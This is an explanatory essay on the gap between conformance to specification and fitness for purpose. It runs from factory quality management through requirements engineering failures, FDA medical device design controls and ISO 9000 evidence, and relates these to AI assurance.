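# Conformance to specification and fitness for purpose in AI assurance

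## What is the difference between conformance and fitness for purpose?

Conformance to specification and fitness for purpose are two standards for judging a product, a service or a piece of software. Something conforms if it meets its specification, a written statement of what it must be or do. It is fit for purpose if it does what the people who use it, or are affected by it, need in real use. Engineers worked out the distinction in twentieth-century factories. It now matters to AI assurance, the work of gathering evidence that justifies confidence in an AI system, because a system can meet its specification without meeting people's needs, or meet their needs without meeting its specification.

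A pastry shop specifies the diameter and sugar content it wants and checks its cakes against those figures. Baudin (2024), in *What is Quality?*, points out that the shop has little choice, because the real test is eating and it cannot eat all its cakes. A cake with the wrong diameter and half the sugar missing is certainly defective, but one that meets both figures may still taste bad, and taste matters more to customers than diameter. Baudin credits Joseph Juran, an American engineer and management consultant, with the terms for this distinction. True characteristics are what users seek, and substitute characteristics are what a producer can observe and use to predict them.

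A product can also depart from its specification and still seem fit for purpose. Baudin recalls a dried-soup plant where a box meant for two meatballs accidentally got three. An engineer there saw no quality problem, since no customer would complain. Baudin answers that the same customer may well complain about the next box, which holds the standard two. So conformance itself has some value to users, because it lets them know what they are going to get.

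### Where the distinction came from

Shewhart (1931), in *Economic Control of Quality of Manufactured Product*, set out statistical methods for keeping a factory's output steady. To control quality, Walter Shewhart, who worked at Bell Telephone Laboratories, first had to define it, and he distinguished two sides. The objective side is the thing as it is, whether or not anybody exists to want it. The subjective side is what people think, feel or sense as a result. He placed goodness on the subjective side because he held that nothing is good apart from some human want.

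For the objective side he had a geometrical picture. Choose *m* measurable characteristics of a relay (an electrically operated switch), say its capacity, inductance and resistance. Each relay is then a point in a space of *m* dimensions. The engineer sets a lower limit *L* and an upper limit *U* for each characteristic, and together the limits enclose a box. A relay conforms if its point lies inside the box:

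*L*ᵢ ≤ *X*ᵢ ≤ *U*ᵢ for every characteristic *i* from 1 to *m*.

That definition of conformance is still about as exact as anyone needs. It reduces a complicated object to a yes or a no, and it lets a factory record a single number for each lot, the fraction that does not conform. Shewhart acknowledged that it leaves a lot out. He supposed that fully describing even the simplest thing would take far more characteristics than anyone can measure. Many of the characteristics that engineers do measure are also only proxies for others. For example, an inspector who judged strength by hardness and density would have rated two of the sixty aluminium die-castings in his table about equally strong. Both had a hardness reading of 70.2 and their densities were almost the same, but one had a tensile strength of 34,860 pounds per square inch and the other 30,496.

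He found the subjective side harder to measure. Following an economist's scheme, he split value into use, cost, esteem and exchange, and remarked that air is useful but has no price, and that people esteem it only when deprived of it. Only use value stays fairly fixed, and he knew of no universally accepted measure for any of the four. A factory needs a fixed number to sort good articles from bad, so he concluded that factory standards must, as far as possible, refer to physical properties. He still wrote that the subjective measure is the one "of commercial interest".

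Shewhart gives the engineer two jobs. The first is to translate human wants into physical characteristics, which takes intuition and judgment because wants differ between people and change over time. The second is to make products that vary from the values chosen for those characteristics by no more than chance allows. Shewhart explicitly limited his book to the second job, and his control limits can't reveal whether the chosen values were the right ones. W. Edwards Deming, the statistician who built on Shewhart's theories and took them to Japan, also saw the first job as difficult. *Three Experts on Quality Management* (Suarez, 1992) quotes him on how hard it is "to translate future needs of the user into measurable characteristics".

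Juran defined quality in terms of the user. Suarez, who attended the Juran Institute's seminars for the US Navy, reports his definition as "fitness for use", with two components. A product must have features that meet the customer's needs, such as a car's fuel consumption or the promptness of a delivery, and it must be free of deficiencies, such as errors in invoices. Anyone the product affects counts as a customer, including people inside the firm. Baudin cautions that the phrase is among several that are hard to find in Juran's own books, though he finds the same two components in the fifth edition of Juran's handbook. This definition makes the customer's satisfaction the test of quality. The quality-management site Transition Support concludes that a product with imperfections can still be a quality product if it is satisfactory in use. According to an article in Quality Digest, Juran's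 successors have since changed the wording to "fit for the purpose", meaning the purpose the customer has in mind.

Philip Crosby, who had become director of quality at the conglomerate ITT, defined quality as "conformance to requirements" in *Quality Is Free* (1979), a bestseller written for managers. As Brown (1983) summarises the book in *Quality management*, Crosby objected that people used the word to mean goodness, relative worth and even whole value systems, which made quality too vague to manage. Two decades later, Crosby (2000), in *Define Quality?*, still rejected goodness as a definition, arguing that people who have to produce quality need one that is "manageable and measurable".

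Crosby measured quality in money. Suarez gives his formula, in which the cost of quality is the price of conformance (what it costs to get things right the first time) plus the price of nonconformance (what it costs to get them wrong). A quality manager can use the price of nonconformance to discuss quality with the finance director in financial terms, track progress, and find where problems start. Juran also counted costs. Garvin (1987), in *Competing on the Eight Dimensions of Quality*, reports Juran's estimate from the early 1950s that avoidable failures cost $500 to $1,000 per productive worker per year. Crosby and Juran disagreed about what spending on quality should achieve.

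Crosby worked in the 1960s at Martin, the American missile builder that started the "Zero Defects" movement, and became the movement's best-known advocate. According to Garvin, Martin needed massive inspection to maintain the quality of its Pershing missile. It then promised the US Army a perfect missile a month ahead of schedule, which left almost no time for inspection. The company asked every employee to build the missile exactly right the first time, and in February 1962 it delivered one that was fully operational in less than 24 hours, when the norm was 90 days or more. Garvin also mentions that the design was sound. The drawings already captured what the missile had to do, so a missile that matched them would do its job. Under that condition, there is almost no difference between Crosby's definition and Juran's, and conformance is the sensible goal.

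### Why a factory manager prefers the measurable definition

A manager has good reasons to side with Crosby even when the design is less certain. An inspector with a gauge can check conformance before the product ships, and a second inspector will usually get the same result. The buyer can write the limits into a contract, and the manager can track failures each month and hold somebody responsible for them. Fitness becomes clear only later, when customers use the product, and it may differ from one customer to the next. Garvin describes two power shovels that each move 60 cubic yards an hour. One has a small bucket and a fast cycle, and can do precision work. The other has a bucket twice the size, works at half the speed, and can handle massive boulders. The factory can certify that both shovels move 60 cubic yards an hour, but which one is better depends entirely on the task.

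Nicholls (1992), in *Is quality free?*, argued against Crosby that conformance and superior quality are different things and that superior quality is certainly not free. The requirements-engineering site Scenario Plus grants that Crosby was clear, but objects that passing a test against the requirements measures quality only if the requirements are complete, correct and up to date, and all stakeholders agree that they are.

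Crosby partly anticipated this problem. He told IndustryWeek that quality meant conformance to "carefully thought-out requirements", and Suarez records his view that problems usually arise because requirements are missing or wrong. But this leaves the hard part to whoever writes the requirements, as Shewhart did in 1931. Crosby's use of "requirements" can also mislead, because his are agreed and clearly stated, and so amount to a specification. It is more useful to keep "requirement" for the need or expectation itself, whether or not anybody has written it down.

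By the 1980s, there were many definitions of quality, and North American manufacturers ranked high quality standards as their chief concern. In *What Does “Product Quality” Really Mean?*, Garvin (1984) found that scholars in four disciplines were writing about quality, each in its own terms, and sorted their definitions into five approaches. Two university teaching pages, *Quality* at Clemson and *Definitions of Quality* at Massachusetts Lowell, summarize each approach in a line, roughly as follows.

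| Approach | Discipline | What quality means |
|---|---|---|
| Transcendent | Philosophy | Excellence, which resists definition |
| Product-based | Economics | The amount of some attribute in the product |
| User-based | Economics, marketing, operations management | Fitness for the intended use |
| Manufacturing-based | Operations management | Conformance to specifications |
| Value-based | Operations management | Quality weighed against price |

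Operations management, the field that studies how to run factories, appears in three of the five rows, so even the specialists had not settled on one meaning. Garvin's purpose was strategic. He thought traditional quality control was defensive, a way to keep failures down, while American firms were losing customers to Japanese rivals who competed on quality. His later article therefore divided quality into eight dimensions, only one of which is conformance. The others are performance, features, reliability, durability, serviceability, aesthetics and perceived quality.

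He also showed that parts can meet their specifications and still work poorly together. If one part is at the bottom of its permitted range and its partner is at the top, both pass inspection, but they fit loosely and the joint is likely to wear out early.

### What ISO 9000 covers on paper

The International Organization for Standardization tried to cover all this in one definition. The 2015 edition of its vocabulary standard, ISO 9000, defines quality as the "degree to which a set of inherent characteristics of an object fulfils requirements". Crosby claimed in 2000 that the ISO 9000 procedures used his definition, and the word "requirements" is consistent with that. But the standard defines a requirement as a need or expectation that is stated, generally implied or obligatory, which is much broader than what Crosby meant. It also treats quality as a matter of degree, whereas Crosby held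 that quality was either present or absent.

For the pastry shop, the stated requirements are the diameter and the sugar, and food-safety law adds obligatory ones. Good taste is an implied requirement, too obvious for anyone to write down, so a cake that tastes bad falls short under ISO 9000 even if its diameter and sugar are correct. In principle, the definition therefore covers both conformance and fitness for purpose, but implied requirements are harder to check. An inspector can look up the stated requirements in the order and the obligatory ones in the law, but must find out what people expect to identify the implied ones.

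### Verification and validation

Software engineers call the two kinds of check verification and validation. Verification is checking that a system meets its specification. Validation is checking that the specification and the finished system meet the actual need. Around 1980, Barry Boehm, an American software engineer, expressed the difference as two questions: are we building the product right, and are we building the right product? In the pastry shop, measuring and weighing the sponge is verification. Tasting it is validation, and so is asking before baking whether the customers want a sponge.

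AI safety researchers also distinguish verification from validation. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) sets out research priorities after a conference of more than 100 participants from 11 countries, and its contributors include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Its glossary, which defines terms only as the paper uses them, explains verification with the question "did I build the system right?" and validation with "did I build the right system?" Boehm's slogan leaves open whose needs count in validation, while the glossary lists those of "the user, developer, or society". These needs can conflict, since a user may want help that the rest of society would rather an AI system refused. Whoever validates such a system therefore has to decide whose needs to check it against, while a verifier can leave that decision to whoever wrote the specification.

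The glossary also separates validation from validity. Validity belongs to a test, and means how well the test measures what it claims to measure.

### Assurance, audit and certification

Assurance is the whole process of gathering evidence that justifies confidence in a system. Song and colleagues define it as determining whether a system performs as intended, which they say requires appropriate specification, validation, design, implementation and verification. On their account, verification is only part of assurance.

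An audit is a narrower exercise in which someone, usually an outside party, examines a system or an organisation against stated criteria. An auditor could in principle adopt a criterion that describes a need, such as that most customers finish their slice. But somebody has to write that criterion first, and they may get it wrong, as with any other specification.

Management-system certification is a step further from the product, because it certifies that an organisation's procedures meet a standard, such as ISO 9001 for quality management or ISO/IEC 42001 for AI. A certified pastry shop has satisfied an auditor that, among other things, it keeps its recipes under control and follows up complaints. A shop that does this will probably sell fewer bad cakes. But the auditor need not have tasted or measured a cake, and the certificate gives no direct information about any particular product.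 A customer who relies on the certificate to find a good cake has to assume that the procedures produce cakes that match the recipe, and that the recipe is good.

Much of what an outside assessor gets to see at a bakery or an AI company is documents, such as specifications, test records, procedures and certificates. What can and can't an assessor establish about a system by checking against documents?

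## How can something meet every written requirement and still fail?

An assessor with a complete specification and enough time can establish that a system conforms to it. To conclude that the system will do its job, the assessor needs two more premises: that the world behaves as the specification's author assumed, and that the written requirements capture what people need. The assessor cannot confirm either premise by inspecting the system alone.

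### What has to follow from what

Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson, who worked on formal methods for software requirements, made this exact in *Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering* (1997). They hold that a finished set of requirements documents should support one deduction:

*K*, *S* ⊢ *R*

*R* is the requirement, a condition that the customer wants to hold in the world. *S* is the specification, which states what the machine must do where it meets the world, such as at its switches and sensors. *K* is domain knowledge, which is whatever is true of the world however the machine behaves. The formula *K*, *S* ⊢ *R* means that *R* follows logically from *K* and *S*, without any further facts about the world. Lecturers at the University of Waterloo, including Godfrey, Berry and Trefler (2023) in *A reference model for requirements engineering*, call this the Zave–Jackson Validation Formula.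 Zave says that the environment is the only thing that matters for requirements.

Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, works through the example of a lift (he writes *E* for *K*). The customer wants the car to come to a floor when somebody presses the button. The program can't move the car. It can only switch a motor and read sensors, so the deduction needs some facts about lifts:

- If the motor is on and set to "up", the car starts to rise within 0.2 seconds.
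- The sensor at a floor is on whenever the car is between 8.25 inches below that floor and 0.25 inches above it.
- If the motor goes off while the car is rising, the car travels another 8 inches and halts.

The program sets the motor to "up", switches it on, waits for the floor's sensor and switches the motor off. The sensor comes on when the car is 8.25 inches below the floor, and the car rises 8 more inches, stopping a quarter of an inch short. The requirement follows from those facts, *K*, and the program's behaviour, *S*.

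Suppose the brake wears and the car coasts 14 inches instead of 8. The program behaves as before, and a proof that it meets *S* still holds, but the car stops 5.75 inches above the floor. The proof covers only the program, not how far the car coasts. Jackson wants this separation, because a specification should let programmers reason about their software without knowing anything about lift shafts. The separation is sensible, but it means that somebody who checks only the program against *S* has no reason to notice that *K* has become false.

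An incomplete *R* causes a different problem. Nancy Leveson's MIT lecture notes, *Software System Safety* (2004), list the hazards of automatic train doors, including passengers being unable to open them in an emergency evacuation. Suppose *R* requires only that the doors stay shut unless the train has stopped and lined up with a platform. Even if engineers proved that the system satisfied *R*, and every fact in *K* were true, passengers would be trapped if a train caught fire in a tunnel. Leveson's version of the rule makes an exception for emergencies.

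Some requirements can't be met by any specification. Jackson imagines a customer who wants the lift to cancel a passenger's request if that passenger gets out early. The sensors in an ordinary lift can't tell one passenger from another, so no program could do this unless the lift itself were changed.

The facts in *K* also differ in how reliable they are. In *From Worlds to Machines*, a review of Jackson's contributions, Axel van Lamsweerde distinguishes natural laws, hypotheses (nobody uses a handbrake below −50°), and expectations about people (a driver who wants to start will press the accelerator). The machine can't enforce any of them, and the expectations about people are the most likely to fail. He also requires all the premises to be consistent with one another, because any conclusion can be deduced from a contradiction.

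### Need, requirement, specification and code

Zave and Jackson's deduction ends at the requirement, *R*, which is already somebody's description of a need. *Correctness, confidence, and context* (Shaw, 2026) adds the need itself. Mary Shaw, a software engineering researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, wrote the paper for a keynote in July 2026. She places the actual need and the requirement on the side of the world, and the system and its code modules, each with a specification, on the side of the machine. Four correspondences between these have to hold.

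| What has to match | Where | Which check covers it |
|---|---|---|
| The requirement and the actual need | In the world | Validation |
| The system specification and the requirement | Between the world and the machine | Validation |
| The system and its specification | In the machine | Verification |
| Each code module and its own specification | In the machine | Verification |

Shaw uses "fitness for purpose" for the match between requirement and need, but also for the overall match between the running system and the need. The second use is more helpful, because a user who gets the wrong result doesn't care which of the four matches failed. According to Shaw, most assurance techniques address the specifications of code rather than the requirements of the system, let alone its fitness for purpose.

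Checking the code can miss faults even in the machine itself. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a flawed configuration file that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, including many at hospitals, banks and airlines. In Shaw's paraphrase of its initial analysis, the company had validated its last code release in February and had released only data that night. Data can crash a system as thoroughly as code can, but Shaw notes that developers validate it less often.

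A requirement about the world depends heavily on who writes it. Shaw retells a case from the philosopher Donald Schön about malnutrition in Cali, Colombia, where experts from eight disciplines proposed eight solutions. Agronomists wanted to farm more land and grow more protein, while public health specialists asked for clean water. In some villages, children stayed malnourished because intestinal parasites gave them diarrhoea, so a project could have met all the agronomists' targets without curing them.

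Shaw considers matching a specification to a requirement particularly challenging, because people are bad at describing everything they want, and because whoever checks the match has to understand both the world and the machine. Jackson's work suggests another reason, which is that events in a machine are clearly defined and most of the world isn't. Engineers build a keyboard's circuitry to register definitively whether somebody pressed a key. An airline's staff can talk about flights all day without trouble, but a programmer has to decide whether a cancelled flight is still a flight, and whether two legs flown by different planes count as one flight or two.

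Zave and Jackson's remedy is to write a designation for each basic term. University of Waterloo's *Terminology* defines a designation as an informal description of what the term means in the environment. Designations help, but because they are informal, a computer can't check them the way it can check a program against a formal specification. Somebody who knows airlines has to judge whether "flight" in the specification means what the airline means by it.

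Much of what that person knows may never have been written down. Shaw distinguishes implicit context, which a careful reader could in principle infer from other information, from tacit context, which people often can't articulate even to themselves. She worries about developers who use plain English to ask a generative AI model for running code, because going straight from one to the other skips the step of showing that the specification is faithful to the requirement. If the model also writes a specification, somebody still has to check it against the requirement.

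### Five routes to failure

Jackson distinguishes these failures from ordinary programming errors, such as those in the Therac-25 radiotherapy machine. In the cases below, the software or equipment can meet its whole specification and still fail because a requirement was missing, wrong or ambiguous, because an assumption about the world was false, or because its use later changed.

Shaw once visited a chemical plant whose owners had just installed a central control room, where operators could monitor data from all over the site. It gave them less control than they had expected. Experienced operators used to anticipate trouble by noticing a new smell, a change of sound or a whiff of oil as they walked around the plant, but they stopped walking around when they moved to the control room. The plant had lost a warning system that probably nobody had thought of as one, so a list of requirements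 for the control room could easily omit it. Even the operators might not have mentioned it if asked.

Leveson sets a demanding standard for completeness: requirements must be sufficient to distinguish the desired software from any undesired program that somebody might build instead. She and her colleagues turned this into about 60 criteria covering start-up, old data, overload and other matters, many of them drawn from past accidents. An analyst using the criteria will find a missing rule for what to do when a sensor stops sending data. The analyst is less likely to find that the requirements omit the smell of oil, because that depends on knowing that the smell matters before checking whether the document covers it.

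A requirement can also be present, clear and wrong. Van Lamsweerde describes an automatic handbrake that is required to release when the engine's speed rises. The reasoning is that engine speed rises when the driver presses the accelerator, and that drivers press the accelerator to set off. But engine speed also rises when the air conditioning starts, so on a hot day the brake could release as required when the driver did not intend to move. Van Lamsweerde finds the flaw by negating each assumption and looking for circumstances that would make the negation true. One of his fixes is a dedicated button. Requirements from an authoritative source can also be wrong. The foundations of the Robin Rigg offshore wind farm failed after the contractor followed an international standard that contained an error.

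The standard example of an ambiguous requirement is a chemical reactor that Leveson described forty years ago and Shaw retells in simplified form. A computer controlled the intensity of the reaction by adding small amounts of catalyst. The requirement for emergencies was "If a fault occurs, leave all controlled variables as they were". The engineers who wrote it meant that the reaction should be kept steady, because they took "controlled variables" to include the reactor's temperature and pressure. The programmers took the phrase to mean values in the software, such as the valve setting. When something went wrong just after the computer had opened the valve to add more catalyst, the computer left the valve open and the reactor overheated.

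A tester who read the requirement as the programmers did would have passed this software. Leveson uses the reactor to illustrate an accident in which no component failed, and her remedy is a rule about the whole plant. Water must be flowing into the condenser, which cools the reactor's vapour, whenever catalyst goes in, so the software must always open the water valve before the catalyst valve. Under that rule, freezing the valves just after the catalyst valve opened would at least have left some cooling. The rule doesn't settle what "controlled variables" means, but it makes the programmers' mistake less dangerous.

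On 14 September 1993, a Lufthansa Airbus A320 ran off the end of a wet runway in Warsaw, and two of the 70 people on board died. An aircraft that deployed its ground spoilers or reversed its engines in the air could crash, so the A320's designers locked both until the aircraft was on the ground. Its computers had to infer that from sensors. The University of Bielefeld (1996) transcribed the official accident report, which gives the conditions:

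- The spoilers, which destroy the wings' lift, extended only if the shock absorbers on both main landing gears were compressed, or if the wheels on both were turning faster than 72 knots.
- The engine reversers deployed only if both shock absorbers were compressed.
- The wheel brakes had a separate condition, which depended on how fast the wheels were turning.

These rules assume that, soon after landing, an aircraft will be pressing down on both main legs or spinning the wheels on both. In Warsaw, the pilots expected wind shear, flew about 20 knots faster than the recommended speed for their weight, and banked right to counter a crosswind. The right landing gear touched down 770 metres along the 2,800-metre runway. The left touched down nine seconds later, at 1,525 metres. In between, the pilot tried the wheel brakes, but they didn't work. The crew couldn't override the lock on the spoilers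 and reversers, which started working only when the left gear touched down. The wheel brakes started working about four seconds after that. The aircraft left the runway at 72 knots and hit an embankment 90 metres further on.

Van Lamsweerde reduces the false assumption to the claim that the wheels turn if and only if the plane is moving on the runway. This fails when the tyres slide on a film of water. The conditions in the official report are more complicated and depend more on the shock absorbers. The investigators gave the cause as the crew's incorrect decisions and actions, and listed design features of the aircraft among the influences on the crew. They said the pilots could still have abandoned the landing. Worn tyres and standing water also contributed.

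The lock still mattered, because while it held, the aircraft used up 755 metres of runway with one wheel assembly down. By rough arithmetic from the report's speeds and distances, if the aircraft had braked from the first touchdown as well as it did later, it would have needed 1,800 to 2,000 metres to stop, and about 2,030 remained. The nine-second delay may therefore have decided the outcome, but the margin is too small to be sure. The investigators found the aircraft serviceable, and its spoilers and reversers operated as soon as their conditions were met.

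Finally, a specification can start out right and become wrong later because people have started using the system differently. Shaw reports a 2026 talk by Lewis Binns about software that measures silicon wafers in a chip factory. His component collected data for its own use, and he changed that data when the manufacturing process changed. The change would have passed a check against the published interface, but other teams complained because they had come to depend on figures he had never published. Even fixing a bug could cause trouble if those teams had already compensated for it.

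Jackson warned that a system can cause such changes itself, because people alter their habits around a new machine in ways very hard to predict. Shaw adds that successful products tend to acquire new responsibilities. If a tool that once made suggestions to an expert now acts unsupervised, a level of confidence that was adequate before may be much too low. This is one reason she would replace fixed specifications with updatable records she calls "credentials".

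### When every item is within tolerance

A specification can even aim at the right value and still be a poor guide to what users get. Shewhart's box from 1931 sorts products into those inside the limits and those outside, and treats everything inside as equally good. Genichi Taguchi, a Japanese engineer, proposed measuring the loss that a product causes by how far it is from its target:

*L* = *k*(*y* − *m*)²

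Here *y* is the measured value, *m* is the target, and *k* converts the squared distance between them into money. The distance is squared because a loss that is zero at the target and grows smoothly on either side is approximately a parabola near the target. To find *k*, a manufacturer needs to know the loss at one distance. For example, if correcting a product 5 units off target costs *A*, then *k* = *A*/25.

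The average loss over many products is *k* times the sum of the variance and the squared distance between the average product and the target. If a factory's output is centred on the target, the average loss is *k* times the variance. Suppose two plants make television sets with a tolerance of *m* ± 5 for colour density, and both are centred on *m*.

| | Plant A | Plant B |
|---|---|---|
| Shape of the output | Uniform between *m* − 5 and *m* + 5 | Normal, standard deviation 1.67 |
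| Sets outside the tolerance | None | About 0.3% |
| Sets within 1.67 of the target | 33% | 68% |
| Variance | 10²/12 = 8.33 | (10/6)² = 2.78 |
| Average loss per set | 8.33*k* | 2.78*k* |

Every set from Plant A meets the specification, but the plant's average loss is three times Plant B's. An auditor who counted defects would rank Plant A higher, because only Plant B has any. Scrapping Plant B's defective sets would hardly help its customers, because those sets account for only about 3% of its total loss. The rest of its loss, and all of Plant A's, comes from sets that pass inspection.

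The result depends on how the loss grows with distance from the target, though. If viewers can't see any difference within 5 units of the target and find everything beyond that unacceptable, the pass-or-fail count is right and Plant A is the better factory. Taguchi's formula is therefore a claim about the people who watch the sets, and in Zave and Jackson's terms it belongs in *K*. A manufacturer would have to test it on viewers, because the factory's own measurements can't show whether it is true.

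According to a well-known story about Sony, American customers in the late 1970s are supposed to have preferred televisions made in Japan to sets of the same design made in San Diego. The San Diego factory supposedly shipped no sets outside the tolerance but spread its output evenly across it, while the Japanese factory shipped a few outside the tolerance but kept most of its sets close to the target.

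The Sony story is weak evidence that televisions served people worse the further their colour density drifted from its target. Writers on Taguchi's methods usually trace the story to an article in the Japanese newspaper *Asahi* in April 1979, and tend to illustrate it with smooth curves rather than factory data. The figures are suspiciously neat. A standard deviation of 1.67 is exactly one sixth of the tolerance width, a textbook value for a process that only just fits its limits, and real factories rarely produce a perfectly flat distribution. Even if the preference was real, American buyers may have had other reasons for it, such as the reputation of Japanese manufacturing. The arithmetic still holds for any product that does get worse for its users as it drifts from its target.

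## What did manufacturers learn from auditing conformance?

American records of medical device recalls give a better idea than the Sony story of how often products fail people despite meeting their specifications, because government analysts recorded the causes. Since 1978, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had regulated how companies made, packed, stored and installed devices, but its rules did not control design before production. An inspector could check whether a factory was building a pacemaker properly, but had much less say over whether its design was suitable.

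### Recalls of devices built as designed

FDA traced about 44% of the quality problems behind voluntary recalls between October 1983 and September 1989 to errors or deficiencies in the design. The devices ranged from patient chair lifts to pacemakers and ventilators. FDA thought that adequate design controls might have prevented these problems, and cited the finding in *Medical Devices; Current Good Manufacturing Practice (CGMP) Final Rule; Quality System Regulation* (1996) as a reason for changing the rules.

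*Medical Device Recalls* (1989), a report to Congress by the General Accounting Office, reproduces the strict definition of a design problem that FDA's analysts used. Part of the design had to perform differently from what was intended even though the device met its approved design specifications, and the cause could not be bad manufacturing, defective materials or improper use. This comes close to defining the gap between conformance and fitness for purpose. The problems in that 44% would have remained even if every factory had built every device exactly to the drawing.

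GAO counted 715 design-related recalls out of 1,635 in fiscal years 1983 to 1988, also 44%. This is weak confirmation, because GAO worked from FDA's computer records and the two counts cover almost the same period. GAO also attributed 28% of recalls to production controls and 9% to faulty components, so checking conformance was still useful.

Some of GAO's examples show what a conformance check could and couldn't catch. In one dialysis unit, somebody had swapped the wires between the transformer and the circuit board, which could have overheated the fluid. An inspector with the wiring diagram could have found that. But no drawing would have revealed that an infant crib could trap and strangle a baby if somebody assembled it wrongly. The crib fits FDA's definition awkwardly because the definition assumes proper use, but a designer should expect tired people to assemble cribs badly. A ventilator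 manufacturer redesigned a transformer without testing it under all operating conditions, so it didn't discover that the alarm tripped the circuit breakers.

The recall data have serious limits. Companies started nearly all the recalls, so most problems entered the records only if a company noticed them and acted. Analysts usually assigned the cause from the manufacturer's own account, and GAO did not verify the data. GAO's *Medical Devices* (1989) adds that only about a quarter of the manufacturers that FDA expected to report device problems did so in any given year.

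Recalls also differ in size and seriousness. One covered 76 cribs and another 74,000 carbon dioxide absorbers, and FDA considered serious harm unlikely or remote in 97% of cases. The 44% is a share of known recalls, and it can't be converted into a share of injuries or the chance that a device built to specification will fail. It could be too high, because a design fault affects every unit and may generate more complaints than one bad batch, or too low, because a factory can find a bad batch with a gauge, while many design faults appear only in use.

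The figure was even higher for software. A later study of recalls from fiscal years 1983 to 1991 traced over 90% of software-related device failures to design errors, generally a failure to validate the software before routine production. This is partly because manufacturing software mostly means copying it, and copying rarely introduces faults, so almost any fault must have been there before production. But a "design error" in software can be a mistake in either the code or the specification, and thorough verification could catch mistakes in the code. So although the figure shows that checking the copying is nearly useless as a test of software, it doesn't show how often software met its specification and still failed.

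### Adding design to the rules

Congress gave FDA authority over device design in 1990, and FDA issued its new rule in October 1996. The rule defines quality as the features that bear on a device's ability to satisfy "fitness-for-use, including safety and performance", which adds safety and performance to Juran's phrase. It also defines verification and validation separately, giving verification its usual meaning. Design validation means establishing with objective evidence that the device's specifications conform with user needs and intended uses.

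The rule also defines process validation as showing that a manufacturing process consistently produces things that meet their specifications. Despite its name, process validation is about conformance, so a company that reports having "validated" something may not have asked whether anybody needs it.

An infusion pump delivers fluid into a patient's vein. Under the 1996 rule, a company designing one first had to write down design inputs that addressed the intended use and the needs of the user and patient. It also needed a procedure for resolving any inputs that were incomplete, ambiguous or contradictory. From the inputs it produced design outputs, such as drawings and production specifications. The company had to verify the design by comparing the outputs with the inputs, and validate it by testing pumps from the first production runs, or their equivalents, in actual or simulated use. It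 also had to hold design reviews that included someone not directly responsible for the stage under review.

The FDA stated that "design verification is not a substitute for design validation". It refused to accept laboratory prototypes for the final validation. Prototype builders usually work under better-controlled conditions and know more about the device than production staff, and manufacturers often change a device to make it easier to produce. A pump that worked well in the laboratory could therefore differ from the one a nurse would use. The FDA also wanted companies to study users from early in the design process and to test whether people could follow the instructions.

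Manufacturers objected to a draft that required the inputs to address the intended use "completely", because nobody can foresee everything. FDA removed the word but kept the requirement that the inputs themselves be appropriate, so a company could not rely on good procedures if its inputs failed to address the intended use. This gave inspectors some power to question a specification. They would still see much of the validation through the company's own design history file, and the rule let the company choose its methods.

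FDA expected the whole rule to cost industry at most $81.9 million a year and to prevent 36 to 44 deaths and 484 to 677 serious injuries annually. That is roughly $2 million per death prevented, without counting the benefit of preventing injuries. These were forecasts, and they are hard to confirm from later recall figures.

In FDA's *Medical Device Recall Report FY2003 to FY2012* (2014), design was still the largest category of causes for fiscal years 2010 to 2012, though its share had fallen from 44% to 36%. The design controls may not explain the fall, because this report grouped the causes differently from the earlier one, counting badly designed or chosen components under materials, and because reporting had changed. Annual recalls rose from 604 to 1,190 over the decade, and FDA attributed most of the increase to better reporting by companies it had cited for reporting violations and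 by makers of radiology devices. From 2010 to 2012, FDA linked recalls to the design controls more often than to any other part of the quality rules, so many companies evidently still had trouble with validation long after the law required it.

On 2 February 2026, the Quality Management System Regulation replaced the 1996 rule. King & Spalding's *The QMSR Goes Live* (2026) explains that the new regulation incorporates by reference ISO 13485:2016, the international quality-management standard for medical devices. FDA also replaced the inspection technique it had used for decades. The law still covers design, and FDA's *Quality Management System Regulation (QMSR)* refers manufacturers to the standard's requirements for design and development, which keep verification and validation as separate steps. An ISO 13485 certificate does not exempt a company from FDA inspection.

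### What ISO 9000 certification predicts

FDA's decision to keep inspecting certified companies seems sensible, given the mixed evidence on ISO 9000, the family of quality-management standards that includes ISO 9001. Researchers have compared companies that do and don't follow the standards, but they have measured different things: whether customers accept deliveries, whether factories follow rules, and whether firms make money.

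The study that examined products most directly is *ISO 9000 Impact on Product Quality in a Defense Procurement Environment* (Blessner, Mazzuchi and Sarkani, 2012). It uses records of 46,541 deliveries of materials from 791 suppliers to a major American military shipbuilder between January 2008 and May 2010, excluding deliveries that had received little or no inspection. A delivery passed if both the goods and the paperwork met the shipbuilder's requirements. The study uses "ISO 9001 suppliers" for those whose quality systems met the standard, whether or not they held a certificate.

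| Deliveries compared | Number | Accepted from ISO 9001 suppliers | Accepted from other suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 46,541 | 94.0% | 96.0% |
| All, ignoring paperwork faults | 46,541 | 97.8% | 98.5% |
| From manufacturers | 30,429 | 92.9% | 96.1% |
| From distributors | 16,112 | 96.0% | 95.8% |
| Parts bought from both kinds of supplier | 5,794 | 95.8% | 95.8% |

Suppliers who followed ISO 9001 had a higher rejection rate overall (6% against 4%, first row), but the difference vanished when the researchers compared deliveries of the same part numbers (last row). Suppliers who followed the standard probably tended to sell parts that were harder to get right. They did better than other suppliers in some product groups, including lighting (97.1% against 86.2%) and weapons and ammunition (98.2% against 73.9%, though on only 191 deliveries).

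The statistical tests also treated each delivery as independent, although many came from the same supplier, so they probably overstated the certainty of all these differences. The matched comparison shows no sign that following ISO 9001 helped or hurt, but it covers only about an eighth of the deliveries and could have missed a small effect. The outcome measured was itself conformance, because the shipbuilder was checking goods against its own orders, so the study doesn't show how well the parts worked at sea.

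Gray, Anand and Roth (2015), in *The Influence of ISO 9000 Certification on Process Compliance*, found a benefit in an outcome the standard targets more directly. They used FDA inspections to measure how well medical device plants complied with the rules for their processes. Plants certified in the early years of the standard's spread complied significantly better than similar uncertified plants. The difference was smaller for plants certified later, and compliance deteriorated over time after certification.

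One plausible reason for the weaker result among later plants is that more of them sought certification for the certificate itself rather than to improve. Blessner and colleagues cite several earlier studies in which firms that sought certification for internal reasons reported more benefit than firms that sought it to win business. A certificate might therefore become less informative as more plants hold one. Separately, the decline after certification means that a buyer who sees a valid certificate may be dealing with a plant that has become less careful since first earning it.

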